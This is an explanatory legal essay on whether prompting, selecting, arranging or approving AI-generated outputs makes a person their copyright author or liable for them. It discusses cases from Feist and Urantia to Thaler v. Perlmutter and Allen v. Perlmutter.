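# Does choosing among AI outputs make a person responsible for them?

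## Authorship, liability and the four things a user does

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music and computer code in response to a request. AI agents, which build on the same technology, also take actions, such as buying things, sending messages and deleting files. Either way, a person can end up with a finished result without having written, drawn or done any of it. The person contributed a set of choices, and courts, copyright offices and other institutions now have to decide how to treat those choices. Some disputes concern credit, such as whether the user is the author of a picture or the inventor of a device. Others concern liability, the legal duty to answer for a harm, when an output defames somebody, copies a protected work or misleads a judge.

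Users do four distinct things with AI systems. Prompting means telling a system, in words or other inputs, what to produce or do. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, a January 2025 report on when copyright covers AI output, gives the example of a request for a "cartoon spaceship". Selecting means picking one or more results and rejecting the rest. The image generator Midjourney shows its user a grid of pictures, with buttons marked U1 to U4 for picking out a favourite. Arranging means putting several selected pieces into an order or composition, as a parent does who turns twelve generated pictures into a bedtime story. Approving means allowing a proposed output or action to take effect, with or without examining it, as a user does who taps "confirm" after a shopping agent has filled a basket with groceries.

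In practice, people move between these acts. Someone who rewords a request five times and keeps the fifth picture has both prompted and selected, and if they post the picture online, they have approved it too. But the acts can have quite different legal consequences, so each case below depends on which of them the user performed.

### Why one prompt gives many outputs

Many rulings rely on the fact that the same prompt, entered twice, usually produces two different results. An image generator starts from random noise, which Midjourney compares to television static. A neural network then removes the noise step by step, using a numerical encoding of the prompt at every step, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. Unless the user locks the seed, Midjourney draws a new whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295 at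 random each time, so the same prompt usually starts from different noise. *Determinism of Randomness* (Yan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the seed alone can greatly alter a picture's composition, its quality and how faithfully it follows the prompt.

Text varies for a related reason. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, and repeats. An operator can switch the drawing off so that the model always takes the most likely token, but even then the answers may not be identical. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls the remaining variation implementation randomness, which comes from the computing system and not from the design of the model. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He describes giving one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with the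 drawing switched off. The model produced 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 responses placed the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the batch size affects the order in which the machine adds numbers, which changes the rounding. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 answers were identical.

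The legal argument is that if identical instructions lead to different pictures, the instructions can't have settled what the picture looks like. The U.S. Copyright Office re-ran one of its own prompts, got a much different image, and took the difference as a sign that the user lacks control. Locking the seed does little to change this, because a user who can get nearly the same picture every time still had no say in what that seed would produce. The Office treats the degree of human control as the issue, not whether anyone could have predicted the result.

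### What copyright protects

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy a work, adapt it, distribute it, and perform or display it in public. In the United States, the right arises as soon as the author creates the work and generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Registration is optional, though American authors generally need it before they can sue. The work must be original, meaning that it comes from its author and shows at least a little creativity. *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025), the leading American appeals court opinion on AI authorship, describes copyright protection as an incentive to produce works that other people could cheaply copy, rather than "a special reward."

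Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Someone who paints an elephant at sunset can stop others from copying that picture, but not from painting their own elephants at sunset. The law professor Daniel Gervais, whose comments the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, applies this to AI with the example of a gallery customer who wants a painting of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance and finds one that fits. The customer is not the painting's author, despite having had the idea before seeing the painting and then choosing it.

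When a customer gives instructions and somebody else carries them out, either may be an author, as two older American cases show. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a nonprofit organisation conceived a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions. The artist was an author because he sketched the design and executed it, while the appeals court regarded the organisation's suggestions as ideas that copyright does not protect. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, a man had a printer rescale and print a collection of maps. The printer made the copies, but the court held that the man was the author because he had directed the work so closely that only transcription remained.

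Much depends, then, on whether an AI system is more like the sculptor or the printer. The U.S. Copyright Office tested this with a prompt for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The image included the cat, the spectacles and the pipe, but not the "highly detailed wood" that the prompt also requested. The system supplied a breed, pose and facial expression that the prompt hadn't specified, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The Office concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then available, do not give users enough control to be authors. That conclusion is now being challenged in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a lawsuit over an image that took hundreds of prompts.

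The Office allowed that better technology might change its answer, and perhaps it will. In the cat example, a better system would include the wood the user asked for. But even a system that followed every instruction perfectly would have to choose the cat's breed if the user didn't specify one.

### The human author

American law also requires the author to be a human being. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system he named the Creativity Machine, and in May 2019 he applied to register the copyright in a picture it had generated, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". On the form he listed the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider, each time confirming that the picture lacked traditional human authorship. He then sued and lost, and on 18 March 2025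 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal.

The Copyright Act never defines "author", so Millett, writing for the court, inferred what an author is from the rest of the statute. Authors can own property, since the copyright belongs to them at once. They die, and the length of protection is counted from their death. They may leave widows, widowers and children, who inherit certain rights. They sign documents. They also form intentions, since two people become joint authors only if they intend to merge their contributions. None of this applies to a machine, and where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools.

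Millett claimed only that the statute as a whole makes best sense if authors are human, and that no single item on the list is a condition of authorship. Plenty of human authors have no children, and, as she pointed out herself, married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that qualified for copyright while the law forbade them to own the copyrights. She also argued from history that the Copyright Office had formally adopted the human-author rule in 1973, and the court inferred that Congress accepted this settled meaning when it passed the 1976 Act.

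Thaler also pointed out that companies, which are not human, can be authors of what their employees create. The court's answer rests on the Act's statement that an employer is "considered" the author. Millett reads that word to mean that authorship transfers from the human who made the work to whoever hired that person, so if no human made the work, there is no authorship to transfer.

The appeals court did not decide whether prompting, selecting or arranging could make Thaler the author, or how much of any of them would be enough, because of how he had argued his case. He had first claimed no human contribution at all, then argued in the district court that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". That court held that he had raised the point too late, and he hardly contested the finding on appeal. Millett wrote that disagreements about how much the AI contributed were "neither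 here nor there".

One sentence of the opinion sounds encouraging for users, because it says that the author must be a human being, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the case, infers that the human-author rule will have little practical effect, since it comes down to naming such a person. That inference seems too quick, because the sentence lists three candidates who might be three different people and doesn't say what any of them has to do. The same passage also acknowledges that the Copyright Office had rejected some applications that listed a human author.

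Thaler asked the Supreme Court to decide whether copyright can cover AI works "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" (SCOTUSblog, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*). The Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment. Such a refusal is not a ruling on the merits and adds no authority to the lower decision, although Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, presents it as agreement with the government and the appeals court. The government's brief had urged the justices to see the case as a narrow one about machines as authors, with no bearing on the wider question of works that people create using AI.

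### Routes to liability

Authorship depends on where the expression came from. Liability depends on other things, and a person can incur it by several routes.

Intent is the most direct of the four. A person intends a harm if they aim at it or act knowing that it is practically certain to follow. Someone who prompts an AI for a fake photograph of a neighbour shoplifting and posts it to ruin him intends the damage to his reputation. If machines "do not intend anything", as Millett wrote about copyright, a court that requires intent has to find it in a person.

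Negligence requires no bad purpose. It consists in failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take, and so causing harm to somebody to whom one owed that care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand put the test as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that checking an AI-written document takes $10 worth of someone's time, and that an error would cost a client $5,000. If one such document in a hundred contains the error, the expected loss is $50 and skipping the check is negligent. At one in a thousand the expected loss is $5, and it may not be. Courts seldom have numbers like these, but the inequality shows why approving without examining can be careless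 in one setting and reasonable in another. It also gives the randomness of AI output a different role from the one it has in copyright. There, unpredictability counts against the user's claim to be the author. In a negligence case it is no excuse, because a user who knows that outputs vary has all the more reason to check the next one.

Under strict liability, a person must pay for a harm even if they took all reasonable care. Textbook examples are the keeper of a tiger and the manufacturer of a defective product. American copyright infringement works in much the same way, since someone who unknowingly copies a protected work still infringes, although innocence can lower the damages.

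Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the job, the employer owes compensation too, even if it trained and supervised the driver well. The doctrine is hard to apply to AI because it requires a wrong committed by someone else, and an AI system is not a legal person who can commit one. Thaler's argument about employers has a similar flaw. A court might get around this by treating the system as a tool, so that what it does counts as the user's own act, or by applying the rules for human agents by analogy. The provider, meaning the company that makes or runs the system, may also be liable for the same harm.

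### Three senses of "responsible"

Calling someone responsible for an AI output can mean that they deserve credit for it, owe compensation for the harm it did, or are to blame. The three often go together. A novelist who deliberately libels an enemy wrote the book, owes damages and did something wrong. But long before AI, a person could be responsible in one of these senses without being responsible in the others.

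An employer can hold the copyright in a manual when all it did was pay the writer, so legal authorship does not always go to the person who deserves it. The nineteenth-century wives, by contrast, were authors, but the law kept the property from them. The delivery company owes the cyclist money though it did nothing wrong. A user who forwards an AI-written accusation without checking it has been careless, but owes nothing for defamation if the accusation happens to be true, because a true statement is not defamatory.

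A ruling about one kind of responsibility does not settle the others. When the Copyright Office refuses to register a user's picture, it does not decide who is liable if the picture defames someone.

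## Feist and Urantia: when selecting and arranging became authorship

Long before AI, people made anthologies, directories and price guides largely from material they had not written. Under American law, such a work is a compilation, and the compiler's copyright depends on how they selected and arranged the material. The leading case, Feist, is about a telephone directory.

### The Kansas phone book

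Rural Telephone Service Company ran the phone system in several communities in northwest Kansas, where state regulation required it to publish an annual directory. Its white pages listed about 7,700 subscribers. Feist Publications produced a directory covering 11 telephone service areas, with 46,878 listings. Feist offered to pay the 11 telephone companies for their listings, and only Rural refused. Feist used Rural's listings anyway. It dropped several thousand that were outside its area and hired people to check the remaining 4,935, who usually added a street address. Even so, 1,309 listings in Feist's 1983 directory were identical to Rural's, including four for fictitious subscribers that Rural had inserted to detect copying.

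Rural sued, arguing that Feist should have collected the same information itself by going door to door or telephoning people. Two lower courts ruled in Rural's favour, but the Supreme Court reversed without a dissent. Writing for the Court in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.*, O'Connor (1991) began with the puzzle that copyright had long covered collections of facts, even though nobody can own a fact and gathering facts in one place doesn't change their nature.

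O'Connor answered that facts have no author. A census taker who reports a town's population did not create the number. But a compiler usually decides which facts to include and in what order, and those decisions can show the little creativity that originality requires. The decisions needn't be new. She wrote that if two poets who have never heard of each other happen to write the same poem, each has a copyright in it.

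Effort alone doesn't make someone an author. Some lower courts had protected compilers for the "sweat of the brow", and one wrote in 1922 that a man who walks through a town recording each inhabitant's name and occupation becomes the author of that material. O'Connor thought this was badly wrong because it gave the compiler control over the facts themselves and forced every later compiler to collect them again from scratch. Copyright, she wrote, "rewards originality, not effort". The Copyright Office now applies that principle against AI users who point to the time they spent prompting.

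O'Connor broke the Copyright Act's definition of a compilation into three requirements. Someone must collect and assemble preexisting material or data; select, coordinate or arrange it; and do so "in such a way" that the result as a whole is an original work of authorship. She emphasized the words "in such a way" because Congress would have had no reason to include them if every selection qualified.

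Rural met the first requirement and failed the other two. It selected the name, town and telephone number of everyone who had applied for a phone, a choice O'Connor called obvious. The choice may not even have been Rural's own, since the state required the company to publish the listings. Rural alphabetized the names itself, and nobody suggested that it had copied the order from another directory, but alphabetical order is "practically inevitable" in a phone book. Feist had therefore copied nothing original to Rural. O'Connor wrote that if this directory qualified, it was hard to believe that any collection of facts could fail.

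The originality threshold is very low, and Justice O'Connor expected the vast majority of compilations to meet it. The statute requires only creative selection, coordination *or* arrangement, so a compiler who selects creatively can still use a conventional order.

### What a thin copyright stops

A compiler who passes the test gets less protection than a novelist. O'Connor called the copyright in a factual compilation "thin" because it covers only the selection and arrangement, leaving the facts free for anyone to use.

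Suppose someone reads three thousand old sea shanties whose copyrights have expired, picks forty, and orders them to follow a voyage from the harbour to a shipwreck. A rival may copy any one of the songs from the book, and probably half a dozen. The rival may also use the book to find out which songs exist, then publish a different collection that includes some of the same ones. But the rival may not publish the same forty songs in the same order. Printing them alphabetically would probably infringe too, because the choice of songs was itself creative.

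If the collector adds notes about each song, copyright covers the wording of the notes as it would any other writing. O'Connor cited an earlier case about President Ford's autobiography, in which the Court had held that anyone could repeat the facts in the book but not Ford's own descriptions of public figures.

O'Connor conceded that this might look unfair, because a competitor can copy much of what the compiler worked to gather. She thought copyright was meant to allow this, since it exists to spread knowledge and only secondarily to pay authors. When somebody assembles AI-generated pictures into a book, other people may therefore copy the individual pictures if no human is their author. The Copyright Office has registered AI compilations on those terms.

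### Chinatown and the law reports

Later courts had to decide how little creativity was enough. In *Key Publications v. Chinatown Today* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York found enough in a yellow pages directory with headings of particular interest to Chinese-Americans. The compiler had left out businesses she didn't expect to stay open very long, a judgement another compiler could easily have made differently.

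Seven years later, the same court refused to protect West Publishing's additions to judicial opinions, whose text nobody owns when a federal court writes them. West put the names of the parties and the dates into a standard form, listed the lawyers, noted later developments such as a refusal to rehear the case, and added references to other series that published the cases an opinion cited. A competitor called HyperLaw planned to copy thousands of these reports onto CD-ROM, without the summaries West's staff had written, and asked for a ruling that it was free to copy the rest. The trial judge agreed. On appeal, Jacobs (1998), in *Matthew Bender & Co. v. West Publ'g Co.*, upheld that decision over one dissent. He was reviewing it only for clear error, so he could uphold it without saying he would have decided the same way.

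Jacobs wrote that creativity in selecting and arranging depends on how many options there are, how far outside constraints rule some out, and whether earlier use has made a particular choice routine. Picking from two or three options is not enough. West listed the lawyers who had argued a Supreme Court case, with their cities, while a rival publication also listed those who had written the briefs, with their firms. Jacobs was worried about monopoly, because if each publisher owned its version, a third would have no useful way left to print the lawyers' names.

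He contrasted West with compilers who had far more room to choose. One had chosen 5,000 "premium" baseball cards out of 18,000. Another had chosen nine statistics, from at least several dozen, to summarise a pitcher's performance. Even twenty statistics would have allowed 167,960 different sets of nine.

West also argued that its decisions were creative in combination, even if each was trivial alone. Jacobs replied that they were independent of one another, each prompted by whatever the judge had cited, and that together they were just obvious choices with no overall purpose. This reasoning could help some AI users, because a person who keeps adjusting a picture until it matches something they have in mind does have an overall purpose, though their claim may be weak in other ways.

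Jacobs recalled the warning in *Key* that a thin copyright is not "anorexic", which means that someone who copies a whole directory can't avoid liability by leaving out one entry.

### Questions for celestial beings

All these compilers worked with existing material. In the pre-AI case that most resembles one about AI, the compilers received the material in answer to their questions, and both sides in court agreed that no human had composed it.

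*The Urantia Book* is the scripture of a small religious movement. Its readers believe that celestial beings delivered its teachings through a patient of William Sadler, a psychiatrist in Chicago. Sadler formed a group of five or six followers, the Contact Commission, which began putting questions to the beings with the help of a larger circle. The answers became the Urantia Papers. Members of the Commission set up the Urantia Foundation, which published the papers as a book in 1955. In 1990 Kristen Maaherra, a longtime reader, put the entire text on computer disks as a study aid and gave the disks away.

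The Foundation sued Maaherra, who admitted copying the book but argued that it had no copyright because it lacked human creativity. The Foundation could not easily reply that Sadler's circle had invented the teachings. Schroeder (1997), writing for the federal appeals court in San Francisco in *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*, ruled for the Foundation without deciding whether the archangels existed. She agreed with Maaherra that Congress did not mean to protect the creations of divine beings and that some human creativity was necessary, then looked for that creativity in what the people had done.

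Schroeder wrote that the beings may have guided the Commission, but its members "chose and formulated the specific questions asked". Those questions helped determine the structure of the Papers, the arrangement of the revelations within each Paper, and the order of the Papers. Citing *Feist*, she held that this selection and arrangement could not have been wholly mechanical or routine, and so met the very low threshold for originality.

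Schroeder did not credit the humans with the revelations themselves. A single revelation, taken out of the context of the book, would be like a fact, and anyone could use it. She cited *Oliver v. Saint Germain Foundation* (1941), in which a publisher claimed that a spirit had dictated the history in its book and sued another writer for using the same history. The publisher lost because the writer had not copied its selection and arrangement. Maaherra had copied the whole book, including its selection and arrangement, so even a thin copyright was enough for the Urantia Foundation to win.

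The comparison with facts is imperfect, because a fact has no wording until somebody states it and so becomes the author of the words, while the revelations, on the parties' account, came already worded. Schroeder found creativity only in the questions and the ordering, and it is safer to read the decision as going no further. She did also say that the people responsible for the "tangible literary form" of the teachings could have claimed copyright as authors, which might suggest that they had some claim to the sentences.

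### The same book before a jury

Six years later another appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, considered evidence that makes the human contribution look smaller, in *Michael Foundation, Inc. v. Urantia Foundation* (2003). A group led by a former adherent had published *Jesus: A New Revelation* in 1999, reprinting 76 of the 196 Papers word for word. The court upheld a jury's verdict for the group, with one judge dissenting in reliance on Schroeder's decision.

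The dispute was about who was entitled to renew the copyright in 1983. If the book was a unified work by the patient, only his heirs could have renewed it, and they hadn't. The Foundation therefore argued that the book was a composite of separate works, or that the Contact Commission had commissioned it. But the jury heard that the patient had announced that he would compose a book, had asked the group for questions, and had delivered the Papers in his own handwriting. The Commission typed them up, corrected the spelling and capitalization, and published them in the order he had presented them.

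When the Tenth Circuit considered whether supplying the questions amounted to commissioning the book, it agreed that the Commission's part was "little more than a reaction to an already ongoing process of creation".

The two rulings are compatible, at least formally. Commissioning and arranging are different legal ideas, the second decision is not binding precedent, and its judges had to accept any verdict that the evidence could reasonably support. The parties in the second case also agreed that the patient, a human being, had composed the text, so nobody needed to look for human creativity elsewhere. Still, if the jury was right about what happened, Schroeder credited the Commission with an arrangement that was mostly the patient's. Nobody can now check how much the questions shaped the answers, because the Commission destroyed its records of them.

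### How far a question is like a prompt

Asking the beings a question resembles prompting. In both cases, a person puts a request into words, something other than a human (as the parties in Maaherra's case saw it) answers at length, and the person has little control over the wording. Schroeder noticed the parallel, remarking that the Copyright Act does not expressly require "human" authorship and that computer-generated works had caused considerable controversy, but she did not need to settle the matter. Millett has since settled it for the federal courts in Washington, D.C.

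Schroeder credited the questions because they gave the book a structure. Somebody who asks about the origin of the universe and then about angels gets an answer on each, in that order. A user who prompts a language model for a book's chapters one topic at a time, and decides their order, has done roughly what the Commission did, on her account. *Urantia* is good authority for giving that user a thin copyright. It is much weaker authority for someone who types one prompt and receives one picture, since a single answer has no order. A prompt that specifies a layout, such as a fox at the lower left with the moon above it, arranges things in the everyday sense, but the statute covers arranging preexisting material, and the fox and the moon did not exist beforehand.

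AI users have one advantage over the Commission because their prompts usually survive. A court can compare the prompt with the output and see which features the user asked for. The comparison can hurt the user's claim to authorship as easily as it helps, as the Copyright Office's test with the cat showed.

### Tending a garden

*Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011) shows how a court may treat someone who starts a process and then tends it. In 1984 the painter Chapman Kelley planted a large wildflower garden in two ovals in Grant Park, and he and volunteers looked after it for years. In 2004 the Park District greatly reduced the garden and changed the ovals to rectangles. Kelley sued under a federal law that lets artists object when someone mutilates certain works of visual art. To win, he had to show that copyright could cover the garden.

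The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against Kelley because it held that a living garden lacks the authorship and stable form that copyright requires, not because it found the garden unoriginal. Gardens, the court wrote, are "planted and cultivated, not authored". Kelley had decided where the plants went at the start, but the court said this was not the right kind of authorship, because natural forces, not the gardener's mind, determine how plants grow and look.

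Copyright covers a work only once its author has fixed it in a medium that lasts longer than a moment. *Shape shifters*, a peer-reviewed article on living art, argues that the court's ruling on stable form distorted the statutory definition of fixation. It suggests that the court more likely assumed, without saying so, that gardens cannot be copyright works. If so, *Kelley* may have little bearing on anything except gardens. The fixation problem doesn't arise for AI pictures anyway, because a saved image file doesn't change.

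The remarks on authorship are harder to set aside. Kelley chose the species, laid out the beds and removed what he didn't want, and the court still looked to what had determined the visible details. An image generator also determines most of the details of its pictures. But under *Feist* and *Urantia*, a person can be the author of an arrangement without being the author of anything in it, and it isn't obvious why arranging flowers creatively should count for less than arranging revelations creatively. The most likely reason is that the arrangement of the Papers lasted. The Commission's ordering went onto about 2,000 printing plates and reached readers unchanged, while Kelley's arrangement started to disappear as soon as the flowers grew.

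### One piece out of many

People who use image generators often keep one picture and discard the rest, which none of these compilers did. A grid of four pictures offers barely more choice than the two or three options that Jacobs found insufficient, but someone who generates several hundred may have enough to choose from. The statute is a bigger obstacle, because it defines a compilation as a collection, and a single picture is not a collection.

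There is a good reason for this. Suppose the shanty collector reads the same three thousand songs and publishes only the best one. If his copyright stops other people from printing his selection, it also stops them from printing the song, but the Copyright Act gives a compiler no exclusive right in the preexisting material. If they can still print the song, his copyright has no effect. If he publishes forty songs, his copyright can protect the set while leaving other people free to print the individual songs. That isn't possible with one song, because the selection is the song itself.

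The AI user can reply that the shanty was there for everyone before the collector found it, while the picture didn't exist until the user asked for it, so an exclusive right in the picture would take away nothing the public already had. This does distinguish the user from someone who discovers a fact. But the argument is now that the user caused the picture to be made, and choosing it afterwards adds nothing to that. Whether causing it makes them its author depends on how much their prompts controlled.

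Recent litigation over headnotes, another part of West's law reports, gives some support for copyright in a single selection. Headnotes are short statements of the points of law in a judicial opinion, and HyperLaw had agreed not to copy them. ROSS Intelligence used them to train an AI system for legal research. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against ROSS and compared the editor of a headnote to a sculptor, who makes a statue by deciding how much marble to cut away. He thought that even a headnote copied word for word from an opinion could be protected by copyright, because the editor had picked that fragment out of the whole. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.*, affirmed his order in September 2026, finding that the material had a "creative spark".

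Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to an expression when there are only a few ways to express the idea. West usually limits a headnote to about 800 characters, which leaves an editor few ways to state a point of law.

Even on Bibas's reasoning, a headnote editor decides where the fragment begins and ends, which most users of image generators don't do. Someone who picks a picture from a grid takes the whole of it, with the edges the system gave it. Cropping that picture would be closer to what the sculptor does.

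## Allen v. Perlmutter: hundreds of prompts and one chosen image

In 2022 Jason Allen won the fine arts competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made mostly with Midjourney. The prize outraged artists around the world, according to 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist*. Allen then applied to register the copyright, and when the Copyright Office refused, he sued it and its head, Shira Perlmutter. The appeals court in Thaler's case had left open whether someone who prompts a system hundreds of times and keeps one result is the author of that result. Allen's case raises that question because he named himself as the author, whereas Thaler had named a machine.

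### How Allen made the picture

The main evidence is what Allen told the Office, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) details. He entered text prompts "at least 624 times", and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four pictures. He chose one, used the "variations" feature to generate four more pictures similar to it in style and composition, and accepted one of those. Then he enlarged it, retouched it in Photoshop to fix flaws and adjust details, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI. The figures, their poses, the composition and the lighting stayed nearly the same as in Midjourney's picture.

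Allen never showed the Office his prompts. He argued that revealing them could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems far less impressive once people know how it works. He described the prompts only by type. Some set the subject and kind of scene, and others set the tone, colours, composition, style or era, and how lifelike the picture should be.

Allen's court papers are more specific about how he made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which shows an opera on a stage. According to the summary in *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), an article for lawyers about the case, Allen says he prompted for women in Victorian dresses, then for a space helmet on each performer, and also for an audience and a window onto the world outside. The judge may be unable to use any details Allen did not give the Office, because a court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only what the agency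 had in front of it.

### The registration he turned down

Allen's application, dated 21 September 2022, listed him as the sole author and didn't mention AI. The Office learned about the AI from press coverage. After an exchange of letters, the examiner agreed that Allen had "added new creative authorship" to the Midjourney picture, and offered to consider registering his own contributions if he disclaimed the rest. A disclaimer is a brief note on the form, like the one someone writes when publishing an old novel with a new introduction. Allen called the requirement "troubling" and declined. The Office refused registration, and refused twice more when he asked it to reconsider.

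Allen could probably have registered the copyright in his retouching. But he wanted copyright in the singers, the hall and the light, which Midjourney had generated.

Allen sued on 26 September 2024 and asked the judge in August 2025 to rule without a trial. The Copyright Office made the same request in January 2026, and Allen filed his last reply on 27 February, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, which is run by the team behind Thaler's case. The case is before Judge William J. Martinez in Colorado. In May 2026, IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) described both requests as fully argued and awaiting a ruling, and said the ruling would probably be the first to directly address how much creative direction is enough for copyright.

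### Oscar Wilde's photographer

Allen relies heavily on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court decided whether a photograph could have an author. Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde, and a lithographic company had copied the picture. The Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and held that Sarony qualified because he had posed Wilde, selected and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and suggested the expression on Wilde's face.

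Allen reads the Court as having looked for the creative choices behind a machine's output, without counting the use of a machine against the person who used it. He points out that he also chose the scene, the colours and the era. He adds that courts have never refused a photographer copyright for lacking "sufficient control" over the result, so demanding such control from him is arbitrary.

The Office agrees that using a machine doesn't disqualify anyone, but points out that *Sarony* did not make every photograph copyrightable. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, wrote that a photograph qualifies to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about things like pose, background and lighting. *Meshwerks* came from the appeals court that covers Colorado, so it binds Judge Martinez.

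The comparison with Sarony is weakest on how directly each man's choices shaped the picture. If Sarony moved a drapery a foot to the left, it appeared a foot to the left in the photograph. Allen could ask for a Victorian dress, but as far as the record shows, Midjourney determined its colour, how it hung and who wore it. Allen's side cites a law review article in which Christine Haight Farley claims that Sarony left the staging and the camera to assistants, which would make him look more like a person giving prompts. The Office correctly answers that the Court never considered the assistants, since the justices relied on a finding that Sarony had done these things himself.

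Allen argues in his motion that "accidental, luck-based creation has a long history of protectability", and street photography lends that argument force. In reply, the Office relies on *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback near a church. The court held that the photographer's copyright did not extend to the pose, the clothes, the church or the blue sky behind it, so a photographer does not own everything that a lucky shot happens to capture.

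That is true, but it is not enough to support the Office's position. Harney still had a copyright in his photograph and could have stopped someone from reprinting all of it, whereas the Office says Allen has no copyright in the Midjourney picture at all.

Photography raises a problem for Allen that neither *Sarony* nor *Harney* brings out. A sports photographer who takes 600 frames of a match and publishes one is the author of all 600 as soon as she takes them, because of where she stood and how she set up the camera. Picking the best one afterwards doesn't make her any more its author. If writing a prompt is like taking a photograph, then Allen is also the author of the thousands of pictures he rejected, and his choosing is legally irrelevant. If choosing made him an author, photographers are the wrong comparison, and he needs another precedent.

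### A clap of thunder

He cites *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951) as precedent. Engravers had copied old public-domain paintings as mezzotints, a kind of print made from a worked metal plate. The federal appeals court in New York held that the prints were distinct versions of the paintings and that copyright covered them. It added that this would be so even if the differences were accidental, for example if a copyist had bad eyesight or a clap of thunder made his hand jump. A copyist who produced a variation this way "may adopt it as his and copyright it".

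This is the main source for authorship by adoption, the theory that a person becomes the author of something unplanned by accepting it as their own. Allen argues that an engraver who can adopt the result of a thunderclap can also adopt the output of a random number generator.

The remark is dictum, meaning that the court did not need it to decide the case, because the engravers had varied the paintings on purpose. A later court also described it as dictum. The remark is still sensible. The same appeals court had noticed six years earlier how hard it would be to separate what is intended from what is inadvertent "in the work of genius". A potter, for example, doesn't plan every crack in a glaze, and a rule that made judges separate the planned features from the unplanned ones would be very hard to apply.

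The Office reads the remark in *Alfred Bell* narrowly, to mean that a person's own expression is original to them even if they didn't intend it, not that they can become the author of expression that came from elsewhere. An engraver startled by thunder still makes the line on the plate with his own hand. Allen might object that he isn't taking another author's work, because the courts have said that Midjourney can't be an author. But nobody owned the wildflowers in *Kelley* either, and Chapman Kelley did not become their author by approving of how they grew.

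The better argument for the narrow reading is about how much of the work adoption has to cover. The engraver worked over the whole plate himself and his hand slipped once, so adoption decides only whether he keeps his claim to one line in a work that was already his. Allen wants adoption to cover nearly everything in the picture.

Treating adoption alone as authorship also gives odd results. If Allen had posted his rejected pictures online, a stranger might have loved one of them. If accepting a picture makes someone its author, the stranger would have as good a claim to that picture as Allen has to the one he chose. The copyright scholars Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, in *Authors and Machines* (2019), tie authorship to conceiving a work and controlling its execution, which leaves little room for a person who only approves the result. The Office's January 2025 report also rejects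 authorship by adoption. *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the copyright blog The Illusion of More, compares authorship by adoption to claiming copyright in a work one has found.

Allen's motion concedes that selecting a shell on the beach "may not make one the owner" of it. He can say, as the AI user could about the sea shanty, that the shell was already there and his picture wasn't. But then his claim rests on what he did before he chose the picture.

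### Clients who knew what they wanted

The Office's view is that Allen gave instructions. Its lawyers compare him to an art collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one, which doesn't make the collector the painter, however many attempts there were.

American courts have decided several cases like this. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort the data. She wrote none of the code and didn't know any programming language, and the court held that she was not an author. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings, and the court held that he wasn't an author either. A sketch is arguably more specific about layout than most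 prompts. The man with the maps in *Andrien* won, but the court insisted that whoever carries out the instructions must only transcribe, without "intellectual modification".

The Copyright Office makes the same point with the prompt "write a poem about copyright law in the style of William Shakespeare". The user chooses the subject and style, and the system chooses the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line.

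These are the Office's best cases, but its lawyers pass over a difference between them and Allen's. In each of them, another person had done the work, so the court was dividing credit between two people who might both deserve it. When a user prompts Midjourney, there is no second person, so refusing the user leaves the picture with no author and free for anyone to copy. As Thaler's case showed, the Copyright Act doesn't make someone an author just because nobody else qualifies, though people who think copyright should reward whoever caused a good picture to exist will find that result wasteful.

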